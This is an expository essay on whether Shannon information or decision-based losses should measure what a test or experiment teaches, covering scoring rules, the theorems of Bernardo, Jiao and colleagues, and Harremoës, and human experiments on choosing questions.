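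The engineer Ronald Howard reached a similar view from a practical standpoint in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He wrote that if losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns the same information to both events. He thought that attempts to use the theory outside communications had "in the large, come to grief", and that this was predictable because a theory of probabilities without consequences could not show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

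The whale steak example is vivid but does little damage to the monist's position. It compares two different events, and a monist can reply that they are equally surprising and that the number was only meant to measure surprise. The two medical tests are a harder case for the monist because they answer the same question about the same patient.

Howard proposed valuing information by what a decision maker would pay a clairvoyant for it. In his example, a company bids for a contract when its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4 and the expected profit is 27/96. Knowing its own cost would raise the expected profit by 1/96, and knowing the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96. Measured to the same precision, the rival's bid carries only one bit more information than the cost. It is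 worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract, while knowing the cost only helps the company adjust its bid. No real investigation of a quantity is worth more than the clairvoyant's information about it, so the company shouldn't pay accountants more than 1/96 to study its costs.

### Is the amount of information something else?

A monist who separates the value of evidence from its amount can reply that test B gives more information than test A, but that some doctors have little use for the extra. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave a motive for this view in 1956, when he derived a measure of the information in an experiment from Shannon's work. He applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and contrasted his approach with Blackwell's.

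The distinction between value and amount is sound. The same weather forecast is worth more to a farmer than to a prisoner, but that doesn't mean the farmer received more information. The reply still needs an independent reason for treating 0.300 against 0.278 as the comparison of amounts, rather than 0.075 against 0.090.

Ignoring the practical stakes does not settle which test is more informative. The philosopher Pruss (2025) compares experiments by how accurate they can be expected to make a person's probabilities. He allows any proper scoring rule, meaning any score under which people do best by reporting what they believe. One experiment beats another under every such rule exactly when Blackwell's condition holds, which gives the same partial order as before. Log loss and squared error are both proper scores, and neither involves a drug or a patient's welfare, but they rank A and B in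 opposite ways. Someone who wants knowledge for its own sake therefore still has to say which errors in a probability are worse. Log loss penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than squared error does and rewards certainty more, which is why B does better relative to A under log loss. Several theorems single out log loss by adding further conditions, and the monist's case depends on how good those conditions are.

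Additivity is a natural candidate for such a condition, since amounts ought to add up. It requires the expected information from two successive observations to equal the expected information from the first plus the expected further information from the second. DeGroot showed that every measure of this kind has this property, although some writers had claimed that only Shannon's does. If the doctor runs test A twice, with independent errors, the first run lowers the expected variance by 0.090 and the second by a further 0.042, for a total of 0.132. Under zero-one loss, the first run lowers the expected number of errors by 0.30. The second doesn't lower it further, because a split result leaves the doctor guessing, so the total is again 0.30.

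DeGroot also considered single results that leave a person less certain, such as the toss of heads that raised the entropy in the ten-coin bag. He argued that such data do not contain negative information, because they show that the earlier confidence was misplaced. He measured the information in a result by how much better the new best action is, given that result, than the action the person would have taken without it. This measure is never negative. Under log loss it equals the divergence of the new probabilities from the old, which is 0.030 bits for heads in the ten-coin bag. Under squared error it is the squared change in the estimate.

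In Howard's bidding problem, the cost and the rival's bid are independent, yet learning both is worth 29/96, more than the sum of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96. The values of the successive steps still add up to the total, as DeGroot's theorem requires, but what each fact contributes depends on the order. Learning the cost is worth 1/96 if the company learns it first and 2/96 if it already knows the rival's bid. In bits, each of two independent facts contributes the same in either order. Bits therefore behave like an amount here, since they can be assigned to each fact without asking what else the person will learn, which is not true of the value of information in general.

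That is an advantage for bookkeeping, but it doesn't make the number of bits a good default for a buyer who doesn't know what a test will be used for. Such a buyer might want to limit the most they could lose by choosing the wrong test. Van Rooyen describes a suitable measure, the deficiency, which is how far one experiment falls short of simulating another. Someone with A can best imitate B by passing on the result for a random 30% of patients and reporting a blank for the rest, which gives 6% of all patients a wrong result. Someone with B can imitate A with at most 65% accuracy, compared with A's 80%. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a person who bought A loses at most 0.06 by not having B, while a person who bought B can lose up to 0.15 by not having A. This buyer should therefore choose A, even though it provides fewer bits.

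Repeating the tests does not guarantee that the one with more bits is better, as repetition did for Kelly's gambler. Suppose a hospital can run either test many times on the same patient with independent errors, which is optimistic, and wants to name the condition correctly. With up to seven runs, A gives fewer errors. B is ahead at eight runs (2.88% errors against 3.33%), A is narrowly ahead at nine (1.96% against 2.02%), and B is always ahead from ten onwards. B's eventual lead matches Shannon's ranking of these two tests, but the ranking fails for the version of A that is right 82% of the time. That version carries more bits than B, yet B gives fewer errors from sixteen runs onwards.

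The number of bits a test carries also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, studied the stricter rule that one experiment must leave less uncertainty than another whatever the starting probabilities. Under this rule a measure of uncertainty generally can't rank every pair of experiments, and Feldman worked out which measures can. Shannon's measure can't rank B against the 82% test. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the 82% test carries 0.320 bits and B carries 0.300. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it, the 82% test carries 0.014 bits and B carries 0.024. A monist can accept this, since what a person learns plausibly depends on what they already believed. But a monist who lets the amount of information vary with the user's beliefs needs a further argument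 for why it mustn't vary with the user's errors.

The amount of information in a test, measured in bits, still has some definite uses. It determines how much storage a hospital needs. With the results of test A on file, recording the conditions of 1,000 patients takes about 722 further binary digits in the limit of efficient coding, and with the results of test B about 700. The number of bits also limits how much a test can improve decisions. By a standard inequality, evidence that carries I bits can improve the average outcome of a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 by at most √(0.347 × I). This limit is 0.31 for test A and 0.32 for test B. Test A comes close to its limit, with an improvement of 0.30 for a doctor who has to name the condition, but test B can't improve the average outcome of any such decision by more than 0.15. A doctor can reject a test that carries a thousandth of a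 bit without considering its purpose, unless the stakes are enormous, because the improvement can't exceed 0.019. When two tests carry similar numbers of bits, as A and B do, the doctor has to know how harmful a wrong prescription would be before choosing.

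## Measuring what an experiment teaches when no decision is in view

Researchers seldom know who will use their published results. The online essay *Expected Information as Expected Utility* describes a scientist planning a trial to find the best dose of a new diabetes drug, who can run only a few tests. Doctors, manufacturers and other researchers will each use the results differently, and the scientist has to choose a design without knowing any of their losses. A monist can argue that Shannon's measure is the right one here, because the scientist wants to learn as much as possible and has no particular mistake to avoid.

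### Lindley's measure

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered a scientist who experiments to gain knowledge, with no decision in view. He treated the unknown state of the world as Shannon's message and the experiment as the noisy line. The information in an experiment is then the average drop in the entropy of the scientist's beliefs, which is the mutual information between the result and the state. The measure needs a prior, though Lindley could compare some pairs of experiments without one. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, describe the measure as widely used for developing priors and statistical models and for designing experiments.

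Suppose the scientist is measuring a quantity, their prior is a bell curve, and the random error in each measurement has the same spread as the prior. Then n measurements provide ½ log₂(1 + n) bits. Three measurements provide 1 bit, 15 provide 2 bits and 63 provide 3 bits, and each bit halves the remaining spread. Under squared error, the first three measurements remove 75% of the original variance, while going from 15 to 63 removes less than 5% of the original variance. A manufacturer who needs the dose only to the nearest milligram will at some point have no use for more precision. A scientist with no use in mind has no obvious place to stop, so it is reasonable to count every halving equally.

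Squared error also depends on how the scientist describes the quantity. Suppose the right dose is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 milligrams. One experiment reveals whether it is 100, and another reveals whether it is 1. In milligrams, the variance starts at 1,998, and the first experiment lowers it by 1,985 on average and the second by 648. But the scientist could just as well report how many patients 100 milligrams will treat, which is 100, 10 or 1, and then the two reductions swap. Entropy and the Brier loss use only the probabilities, so under either description each experiment provides 0.918 bits and lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.333. The example therefore counts against squared error in milligrams but doesn't favour Shannon's measure over the Brier loss.

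Lindley later argued that scientists can do their work without knowing what decisions it will inform. In *The distinction between inference and decision* (1977), he wrote that every decision about an unknown quantity "requires the same inferential statement", namely the probabilities of the possible states given the data. Scientists should therefore publish those probabilities, and readers can apply their own losses when choosing an action. This argument still doesn't provide a way to compare two experiments, because it doesn't measure how much better one set of probabilities is than another.

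### Scoring a reported belief

José Bernardo, a student of Lindley's, supplied the comparison in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), from which the online essay takes its title. He started from the standard advice to choose the design with the highest expected utility, and objected that a scientist usually has no "clear idea of the utility of his results". He therefore treated the report itself as the decision. The scientist announces probabilities Q, the true state is revealed, and a scoring rule assigns a loss. DeGroot notes that Good had discussed the same example in 1969.

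Bernardo put three conditions on the rule. It must be smooth, so that the loss has a well-defined slope as the report changes. It must reward honesty, which means that the scientist's expected loss is lowest when they announce what they believe, and only then. And it must be local, which means that the loss depends on the probability the scientist gave to the true state and not on how they divided the rest. He proved that any such rule has the form

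loss = a + λ log(1/q)

where q is the probability given to the true state, λ is a positive constant, and a may depend on the true state but not on the report.

The proof needs only a little calculus. Let g₁(q) be the loss when state 1 is true and the scientist gave it probability q, and define g₂ and g₃ similarly. A scientist who believes P and announces Q expects a loss of Σ p g(q). Suppose they start from an honest report and move a tiny amount of probability ε from state 2 to state 1. Their expected loss changes by about

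ε × [p₁ g₁′(p₁) − p₂ g₂′(p₂)]

where g′ is the slope of g. If the bracket were not zero, a small lie in one direction would pay, so the two terms must be equal whatever the scientist believes. Now hold p₁ fixed and move probability between states 2 and 3. The first term doesn't change, so the second can't change either, even though p₂ does. Each term is therefore a constant, −λ, and the slope of g at p is −λ/p. The only functions with that slope are a + λ log(1/p). Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, gives a fuller proof that does not assume smoothness.

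The constants do not affect the choice of experiment. The scientist's expected value of a is the same before the experiment as on average afterwards, so it cancels, and λ only sets the unit. The expected gain from an experiment is therefore its mutual information, as Lindley had proposed.

Bernardo's argument also gives the pluralist some support, because it makes Shannon's measure a special case of expected utility, as DeGroot saw it. The monist then has to claim that scientists who report beliefs should all use the same loss, and that claim depends on whether scores should be local.

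### Should a score look only at the truth?

Two scientists each gave the true hypothesis a probability of 1/2. One put the other half on a single false hypothesis, and the other split it evenly between two. Both have a log loss of 1 bit, but their Brier losses are 0.5 and 0.375, because the Brier loss depends on every probability in the forecast, as Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry point out in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011).

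One reason to prefer the local score, log loss, is that it always favours the same theory as the data do under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Under that rule, the odds between two theories shift by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened, and the probabilities they assigned to other results make no difference. The difference between the theories' total log losses is the logarithm of that shift. The Brier loss, by contrast, can favour a theory because of how it spread probability over results that didn't occur.

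A second reason concerns ruling out false hypotheses. Suppose a person gives three hypotheses probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the first is true. Evidence then eliminates the third without changing the relative odds of the other two, which leaves 1/4 and 3/4. The person's Brier loss rises from 1.102 to 1.125, even though they have only ruled out a false hypothesis. Their log loss falls from 2.81 bits to 2. An elimination like this improves any local score that rewards a higher probability for the truth. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argued from such cases that the Brier loss does not really measure accuracy.

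*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. If the right dose is 50 milligrams, a scientist who gave 20% probability to 50 and 40% each to 45 and 55 has done better than one who gave 20% to 50 and 40% each to 5 and 500. Log loss gives both 2.32 bits. This is an argument against locality, but it doesn't favor the Brier loss, which gives both scientists 0.96 because it treats all wrong answers alike. The paper recommends weighted scoring rules instead.

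Dawid and colleagues considered a weaker form of locality, in which a score may also use the probabilities of outcomes next to the true one, such as the next whole number up or down. Many honest scores satisfy this condition, and some are more convenient than log loss because they work when the forecaster knows the probabilities only up to a common factor. Dawid and colleagues use such scores to estimate the number of fish in a lake, including those never caught, from how often people catch the same fish again. In *Proper local scoring rules*, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011) describe a similarly large class of scores for continuous quantities.

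Other conditions single out other scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of axioms published in 2010, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, that both lead to the Brier loss. McCutcheon writes that the Brier loss is the most popular rule in the philosophers' debate and that many investigators are "implicitly pluralistic". In statistics, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the log score arguably the most popular and important. The online essay on Bernardo praises his theorem but says that locality is harder to motivate than honesty. Someone who thinks Shannon information is the only sensible measure would do better to start from a condition that fewer people dispute.

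### Merging outcomes that the evidence cannot tell apart

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proposed such a condition in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They define the benefit of evidence as how much it reduces the lowest achievable expected loss. This is the same loss-based information used to compare the two medical tests. They then ask which losses make this benefit meaningful.

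Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 1/2 and otherwise has one of two strains of an infection, each with probability 1/4. A test reveals with certainty whether the patient is infected, but not which strain they have. The clinic can list the strains separately or merge them into a single outcome, "infected". Jiao and colleagues require that merging outcomes the evidence can't tell apart does not raise the benefit of the evidence.

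| Loss | Risk before the test, strains separate | Risk after | Benefit | Risk before the test, strains merged | Risk after | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 1.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Brier loss | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Merging the strains leaves the benefit at 1 bit under log loss, but raises it under the Brier loss and doubles it under zero-one loss, so the Brier and zero-one losses break the rule. Under both, the gap between the benefit with and without merging widens as the clinic lists more strains. With ten equally likely strains listed separately, the benefit is 0.05 under zero-one loss and 0.275 under the Brier loss, but still 1 bit under log loss.

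Listing more strains can even change which test looks better. The doctor's test A is right 80% of the time, and test B identifies the condition for 30% of patients and otherwise comes back blank. When the doctor has to name the condition, A reduces the chance of error by 0.30 and B by 0.15. Suppose the disease turns out to have three equally common strains, which neither test can distinguish, and the doctor now has to name the strain. A then reduces the chance of error by 0.033 and B by 0.050, so B now looks better. The Shannon information from each test stays the same, at 0.278 bits for A and 0.300 bits for B.

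The Brier loss can shift in the same way when there are three conditions. If they are equally likely, a test that detects the first and a test that detects the second each have a benefit of 0.333. If the clinic lists two equally likely strains of the first condition separately, the benefits become 0.222 for the first test and 0.306 for the second. Each test provides 0.918 bits of Shannon information whether or not the strains are listed separately.

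Jiao and colleagues proved that, with three or more outcomes, a benefit that satisfies their axiom must be mutual information, up to a constant factor. The proof recovers Shannon's rule for choices made in two stages. Let s be the total probability of two outcomes that the evidence can't tell apart, and t the first outcome's share of s. The evidence can change s but not t. If the two outcomes are merged, a coin toss unrelated to the evidence could split them again, so the axiom applies in both directions and merging must leave the benefit unchanged. The benefit therefore can't depend on t.

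The risk can still depend on t, but only through a term of the form s × U(t). Such a term cancels from the benefit because the average of s after the evidence equals its value before. The risk therefore has the form

s × U(t) + E

where E depends on s and on the probabilities of the other outcomes. The first term is the uncertainty about which of the two outcomes occurred, weighted by the probability that it was one of them. Shannon assumed this structure, and here it follows from the axiom. Renaming the outcomes can't change the benefit either, so the same must hold for every pair of outcomes. Jiao and colleagues show that the only functions that meet all these requirements at once are multiples of Shannon entropy, apart from terms that cancel.

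This answers the pluralist's earlier question about why uncertainty should add up by a plain average. It has to if the benefit of evidence is a drop in risk, and if that benefit isn't affected by distinctions the evidence has no bearing on.

### Two kinds of data processing

The condition that Jiao and colleagues call the Data Processing Axiom is easy to confuse with the data processing inequality. The inequality concerns changes to the evidence, such as a friend's unreliable report of a coin toss, while the axiom concerns changes to the list of outcomes that the evidence is about. In the strains example, only that list changes, and the test and its results stay the same. Every loss-based measure satisfies the inequality, but those based on the Brier and zero-one losses violate the axiom.

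Under Shannon's measure, rules about processing the evidence are easy to confuse with rules about processing the outcomes, because mutual information is symmetric. The test result and the patient's condition each carry 1 bit about the other, and a rule about processing the evidence is therefore also a rule about processing the outcomes. The Brier loss is not symmetric. The test has a benefit of 0.375 for someone forecasting the condition, while knowing the condition has a benefit of 0.5 for someone forecasting the test result.

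Jiao and colleagues note that the axiom is weaker than a general rule that processing the outcomes can never produce a gain, because it covers only processing that keeps everything the evidence bears on. This makes the theorem stronger, since the same conclusion follows from a weaker assumption.

### The exception for two outcomes

The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Merging them would leave nothing to find out, so the axiom can only require that swapping their names make no difference. Jiao and colleagues show that any measure that treats the two outcomes alike satisfies the axiom. Log loss, squared error and zero-one loss all qualify, so the theorem doesn't determine whether test A or test B is more informative about a patient with one of two conditions. Bernardo's theorem also fails in this case, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other,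 which makes every score local.

Even the requirement about names excludes some ordinary losses. A doctor who thinks missing the disease is worse than treating a patient unnecessarily has a loss that isn't symmetric between the two conditions, which violates the axiom.

A monist could require that a doctor's loss for two conditions come from an acceptable loss for three, since a patient with two possible conditions can be treated as having three, one with probability zero. The loss would then have to be log loss, and B would be the more informative test. But a doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient with two possible conditions already has a complete problem, and that problem doesn't determine how the loss should extend to a third condition.

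### Does merging change the task?

A pluralist can object that the clinic's two lists describe different jobs, so the test's benefit need not be the same for both. If the strains need different drugs, a doctor who sees a positive result still has to guess, and half of those guesses will be wrong. Under zero-one loss, 0.25 is then the correct measure of the errors the test prevents. If both strains respond to the same drug, the test prevents twice as many errors, and 0.5 is correct.

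Jiao and colleagues argue that without their axiom there would be "no unique value" for the benefit of the evidence. To a pluralist, this assumes the point in dispute. The benefit has a unique value once the outcomes and the loss are fixed, and that value changes when the outcomes change, as a pluralist would expect.

The monist's best answer is that a scientist with no decision in view has no fixed list of possibilities to distinguish. Some readers will need to know the strain and others won't, and researchers may discover more strains next year. If the scientist rated the test by zero-one loss, discovering that the infection has ten strains would cut the rating from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the test and the patients hadn't changed. A scientist who wants to say how much a test shows about its subject has good reason to avoid such a measure.

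This answer is convincing for the scientist and much less so for the doctor, whose list of outcomes comes from the available treatments. Even the scientist has to make the strong assumption that the value of a distinction depends only on the probabilities. Learning whether the patient is infected is worth 1 bit, and then learning the strain is worth half a bit on average, whether the strains differ in how they kill people or in some harmless chemical marker. Yet a scientist who can't put a number on the consequences may still be sure that one of these distinctions matters more.

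The theorem also assumes that the benefit of evidence is a drop in risk. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, starts from a weaker condition, mainly that a measure respect Blackwell's ordering, so that an experiment never scores lower than a noisy copy of itself. Many measures qualify, including Lindley's, and some of them are not drops in uncertainty. Ginebra concludes that the information in an experiment usually has many dimensions and that no single number can capture it completely. People who need to rank experiments have to choose the aspect they care about most.

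### When the conditions hold

Harremoës connects the arguments from locality and from merging through regret, the extra expected loss of a person who acts on one set of probabilities when another is correct. Under log loss, regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. He proves that, with three or more outcomes, regret must be a multiple of this divergence if it meets any one of three equivalent conditions: it is local, it stays the same when both sets of probabilities are processed in a way that can be undone (he calls this sufficiency), or no processing can raise it.

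Suppose the correct probabilities for the two strains and for health are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a doctor believes 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. Merging the strains loses no information that distinguishes the correct probabilities from the doctor's, since the strains are equally likely under both. The regret under log loss is 0.208 bits before and after the merger, but under the Brier loss it rises from 0.094 to 0.125.

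Because sufficiency and locality are equivalent, anyone who wants to give credit for near misses has to give up both. A monist can take this as support for locality, since sufficiency seems more compelling and implies locality. A pluralist can argue instead that any good reason for treating some errors as worse than others is also a reason against sufficiency.

Harremoës himself uses the conditions to find out where Shannon's measure applies, and says they often fail. They fail for codes whose codewords have a whole number of digits, and hold only in the limit as the encoder spreads the rounding over longer and longer sequences. They also fail for most investments, even when the investor reinvests everything, as Kelly's gambler did. In his example, one of two shares doubles in price each day and the other halves. If the second share has at most a 20% chance of doubling, the investor maximises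 long-run growth by putting everything into the first. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a tip moves it to 5% or 15%, each half the time. The tip carries 0.021 bits, but the investor makes the same investment either way and gains nothing from it. Harremoës shows that an investor's regret satisfies his conditions only when each asset pays out in just one outcome, as a bet on a horse does.

### A guarantee for many losses at once

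A scientist who doesn't know the readers' losses might settle for a report that serves most of them tolerably well. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that log loss provides this kind of safety for forecasts of two outcomes. They consider losses that are smooth, reward honesty and are convex, which means that they have no dips that could trap an optimiser. For every such loss, the regret is at most a constant times the regret under log loss, measured with natural logarithms. The constant depends only on how sharply the loss's generalised entropy curves at even odds. For squared error, the bound is

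(p − q)² ≤ D(P‖Q)

where p is the correct probability and q the forecast. A forecaster whose regret under log loss is at most 0.01 therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 under squared error too.

Low regret under another loss does not guarantee low regret under log loss. If the chance of rain is 1% and the forecaster says 0, the regret is 0.0001 under squared error and infinite under log loss. Painsky and Wornell found this problem among 33,134 Australian Bureau of Meteorology forecasts from three days in April 2016, counting more than 2 millimetres as rain. In several cases the Bureau forecast a zero chance of rain and it rained, so its log loss was infinite. Painsky and Wornell then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula fitted to January's data by minimising log loss.

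| Forecasts | Zero-one loss (predicting rain from 35%) | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0898 | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Adjusted | 0.0901 | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The adjustment removed the infinite loss and barely changed the other two. The test is modest because the adjustment used only the Bureau's own forecasts, but it shows how a forecaster can protect readers who need to avoid false certainty while making the forecasts hardly any worse for other readers.

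Painsky and Wornell extend the bound to more than two outcomes for losses whose curvature stays within limits. They also identify a drawback, that log loss converges more slowly than the losses it bounds. For an event with a probability of 1%, a small forecasting error increases log loss about 50 times as much as it increases squared error, so a forecaster may have to work hard to reduce a log loss that most readers would hardly notice.

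The guarantee applies to forecasts, not to rankings of experiments. Mutual information is an average of divergences, so the bound implies that a test's mutual information, in natural units, is at least as large as its benefit under squared error. Tests A and B both satisfy the bound, but the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, say that this result and the theorem of Jiao and colleagues partly explain why mutual information works well as an objective in machine learning, but that a complete justification is "still awaited".

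A pluralist can also deal with unknown readers by averaging over the decisions they might face. The philosopher Levinstein uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to show that, under natural assumptions, this averaging produces a score that rewards honesty. With two conditions, each decision depends on a cutoff, and the doctor treats the patient if the probability of disease is above it. Test A is better for cutoffs between 29% and 71%, and test B is better for all the others. If the doctor gives every cutoff equal weight, and scales each decision so that the losses from its two possible errors add up to 1, the average loss is proportional to squared error and test A scores better.

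Log loss is also an average of this kind, but with unequal weights. By Painsky and Wornell's formula, the weight on a cutoff t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a cutoff of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 50%, which is why test B scores better under log loss. Ranking the tests in bits therefore amounts to assuming that many readers will act only when they are nearly certain. That may be a reasonable guess about readers of a safety trial, but a scientist who expects most readers to act on the balance of probabilities should prefer test A.

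## Choosing the next question: people and learning machines

Someone who can ask only one question has to judge how useful it will be before hearing the answer. Ranking questions by how many bits they should provide can give the opposite order from ranking them by how many mistakes they should prevent, as it did for the two medical tests. Psychologists have designed experiments in which the two rankings conflict to find out which one people follow. Computer scientists face the same conflict when a program has to choose the examples it will learn from.

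### One look at a plankton specimen

*Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) tested several ways of valuing a question. Information gain is the psychologists' name for mutual information. Probability gain, the expected increase in the chance of guessing right, is their name for loss-based information under zero-one loss. Impact is the expected total change in the probabilities, whether they rise or fall. A cruder rule counts only the chance that the answer will remove all uncertainty. Earlier experiments could not distinguish the main theories, so Nelson and colleagues used a computer to search for tasks where the theories made very different predictions.

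In one experiment, 129 students in San Diego learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species, A and B. The specimens differed in two features, such as the eye and the claw. During training, students saw both features, guessed the species and learned at once whether they were right. Training continued until the student almost always made the best possible guess, which took the median student between 690 and 1,082 specimens, depending on the task. The 113 students who got that far then sorted 101 more specimens with both features hidden, and could uncover only one feature per specimen.

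In one task, 70% of the specimens belonged to species A and the rest to species B. One form of the eye occurred in 24% of species B and never in A. One form of the claw occurred in 57% of species A and never in B. The claw identifies the species of 40% of specimens, but the rest are then equally likely to be A or B. A student who looks at the claw is therefore right at most 70% of the time, the same as one who always answers "A" without looking. The eye identifies only 7.2% of specimens as B, but always answering "A" would get all of those wrong, so looking at the eye raises accuracy to 77.2%. The claw still carries more information about the species, 0.280 bits compared with 0.135 for the eye.

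The table gives the figures for all four tasks. In each task, "the eye" means the feature that improves accuracy more. The last two columns show how many students preferred the eye, first after training and then when they read the same probabilities as written percentages.

| Task | Bits, eye | Bits, claw | Extra correct guesses per 100, eye | Extra correct guesses per 100, claw | Preferred the eye after training | Preferred the eye from written numbers |
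|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.280 | 7.2 | 0 | 82% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.280 | 8.7 | 0 | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.166 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.280 | 25.0 | 0 | 97% | 58% |

In Tasks 1 and 2, accuracy made a different prediction from all the other theories, and most trained students chose as accuracy predicted. The preference was strong, with the median student uncovering the eye in 100 of the 101 trials over the four tasks. When Nelson and colleagues made two features statistically identical, the median student uncovered the one they favoured only 64% of the time, so habit alone doesn't explain the result.

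A follow-up experiment tested whether students would prefer the feature with more bits when two features improved accuracy equally. Both features raised the chance of a right guess from 50% to 75%, but one carried 0.311 bits and sometimes gave certainty, while the other carried 0.189 bits and never did. Only 12 of 22 students preferred the feature with more bits. That is too few students to rule out a weak preference, but the result gives no sign of a strong one. Students favored accuracy less strongly in another task, where 6 of 20 chose a feature that could give certainty over the most accurate feature, which could not.

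The students chose differently when they worked from written numbers. They read about invisible aliens of two species, some of whom wore hula hoops or gurgled, and ranked the questions they could ask. In tasks 1 and 2, most of them preferred the feature that provided more bits, and in tasks 3 and 4 their choices were close to chance. A student's choice after training did not predict their choice from written numbers.

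### When right answers pay differently

Students in these experiments had no reason to care more about one species than the other. *Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012) added a reason by varying the pay for correct answers. Volunteers in Berlin trained on similar plankton and could then uncover one feature of each specimen before identifying its species. Under equal pay, every correct answer earned €2. Under unequal pay, a correct answer still earned €2 for the rarer species, but €1 for the more common one in the first task and €0.20 in the second.

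| Task | Feature | Bits | Average pay per specimen, equal pay | Average pay per specimen, unequal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eye | 0.050 | €1.28 | €0.88 |
| 1 | Claw | 0.113 | €1.13 | €1.00 |
| 2 | Eye | 0.316 | €1.64 | €0.72 |
| 2 | Claw | 0.224 | €1.28 | €0.78 |

In both tasks, the eye earns more under equal pay and the claw earns more under unequal pay. The claw gives more bits in the first task and the eye gives more in the second, whatever the pay, because the number of bits depends only on the probabilities.

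In the first experiment, volunteers saw a smiling face for each right answer and a frowning face for each wrong one during training, and were told about the money only afterwards. Under equal pay, 27 of 39 mostly uncovered the eye. Under unequal pay, 28 of 38 did so too, although the claw would have earned them more. They estimated the probabilities well, so poor knowledge of the plankton doesn't explain the mistake.

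In the second experiment, the training itself awarded points in the unequal proportions. This was much harder to learn, because the best answer was sometimes the less likely species, and only 43 of 80 volunteers mastered it, compared with 80 of 91 before. All 20 successful learners who then worked for unequal pay correctly preferred the claw. So did 21 of the 23 who worked for equal pay, although looking at it then barely helped. Meder and Nelson conclude that people look for what was useful during training and adjust very little when someone announces new payoffs.

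The two experiments used the same plankton with the same probabilities and produced opposite preferences. No measure that uses only the probabilities, Shannon's included, can describe both.

### A family of entropies with two settings

Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, looked for a measure that would fit as many such results as possible. They used a family of entropies that Sharma and Mittal proposed in 1975, with two adjustable numbers, the order r and the degree t:

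H(r, t) = [1 − (Σ pʳ)^((t − 1)/(r − 1))] / (t − 1)

When r or t equals 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the entropy is the limit as r or t approaches 1. The family includes several familiar measures.

| Order | Degree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The number of possibilities still open, minus one |
| 0 | 1 | Hartley's measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities still open |
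| 1 | 1 | Shannon entropy |
| 2 | 2 | The Brier entropy, 1 − Σ p² |
| Infinity | 2 | The chance that the best guess is wrong |

The order determines how much unlikely possibilities count. At order 0, every possibility with a nonzero probability counts equally, and at infinite order only the most likely one matters. Suppose one of three viruses caused an infection, and a doctor gives them probabilities of either 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 or 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Shannon entropy is higher for the second set (1.18 bits against 1.12) because the first nearly rules out one virus. But the chance that the doctor's best guess is wrong is higher for the first set (0.51 against 0.30).

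The degree determines how much certainty is worth. If the order stays the same, changing the degree never changes which of two sets of probabilities is more uncertain, but it can change which question is better. In a game where a player has to find one face among 40 by asking yes-or-no questions, a question that splits the faces 20 to 20 provides 1 bit by Shannon's measure, and a question about a single face provides 0.169 bits. Under zero-one loss, the two questions are equally good, because either one raises the chance of a right guess from 1 in 40 to 2 in 40. Crupi and colleagues prove that the ranking of questions in this game depends only on the degree. Below degree 2 the even split is best, at degree 2 all questions tie, and above degree 2 a question about a single face is best.

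Members of the family with degree below 2 − 1/r can give a question negative value, because their entropy is not a concave function of the probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, and a test either proves the first possibility or leaves all three equally likely. With order 20 and degree 0, this test scores lower than an irrelevant one. DeGroot's condition that a measure of uncertainty be concave rules these members out.

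People playing the game with faces like to split them about evenly, which fits Shannon's measure but not zero-one loss. The trained plankton sorters' choices fit zero-one loss instead. Crupi and colleagues point out that one member of the family, with order 10 and degree 1.9, fits both results. For the first plankton task it gives the eye 0.080 and the claw 0.023, and in the game it gives the even split 0.035 and the single face 0.028. It also agrees with an older medical study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, in which people rated the usefulness of tests on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave 0.48 to a test that could not change the most likely diagnosis and 0.09 to a completely irrelevant test, although both are worthless under zero-one loss.

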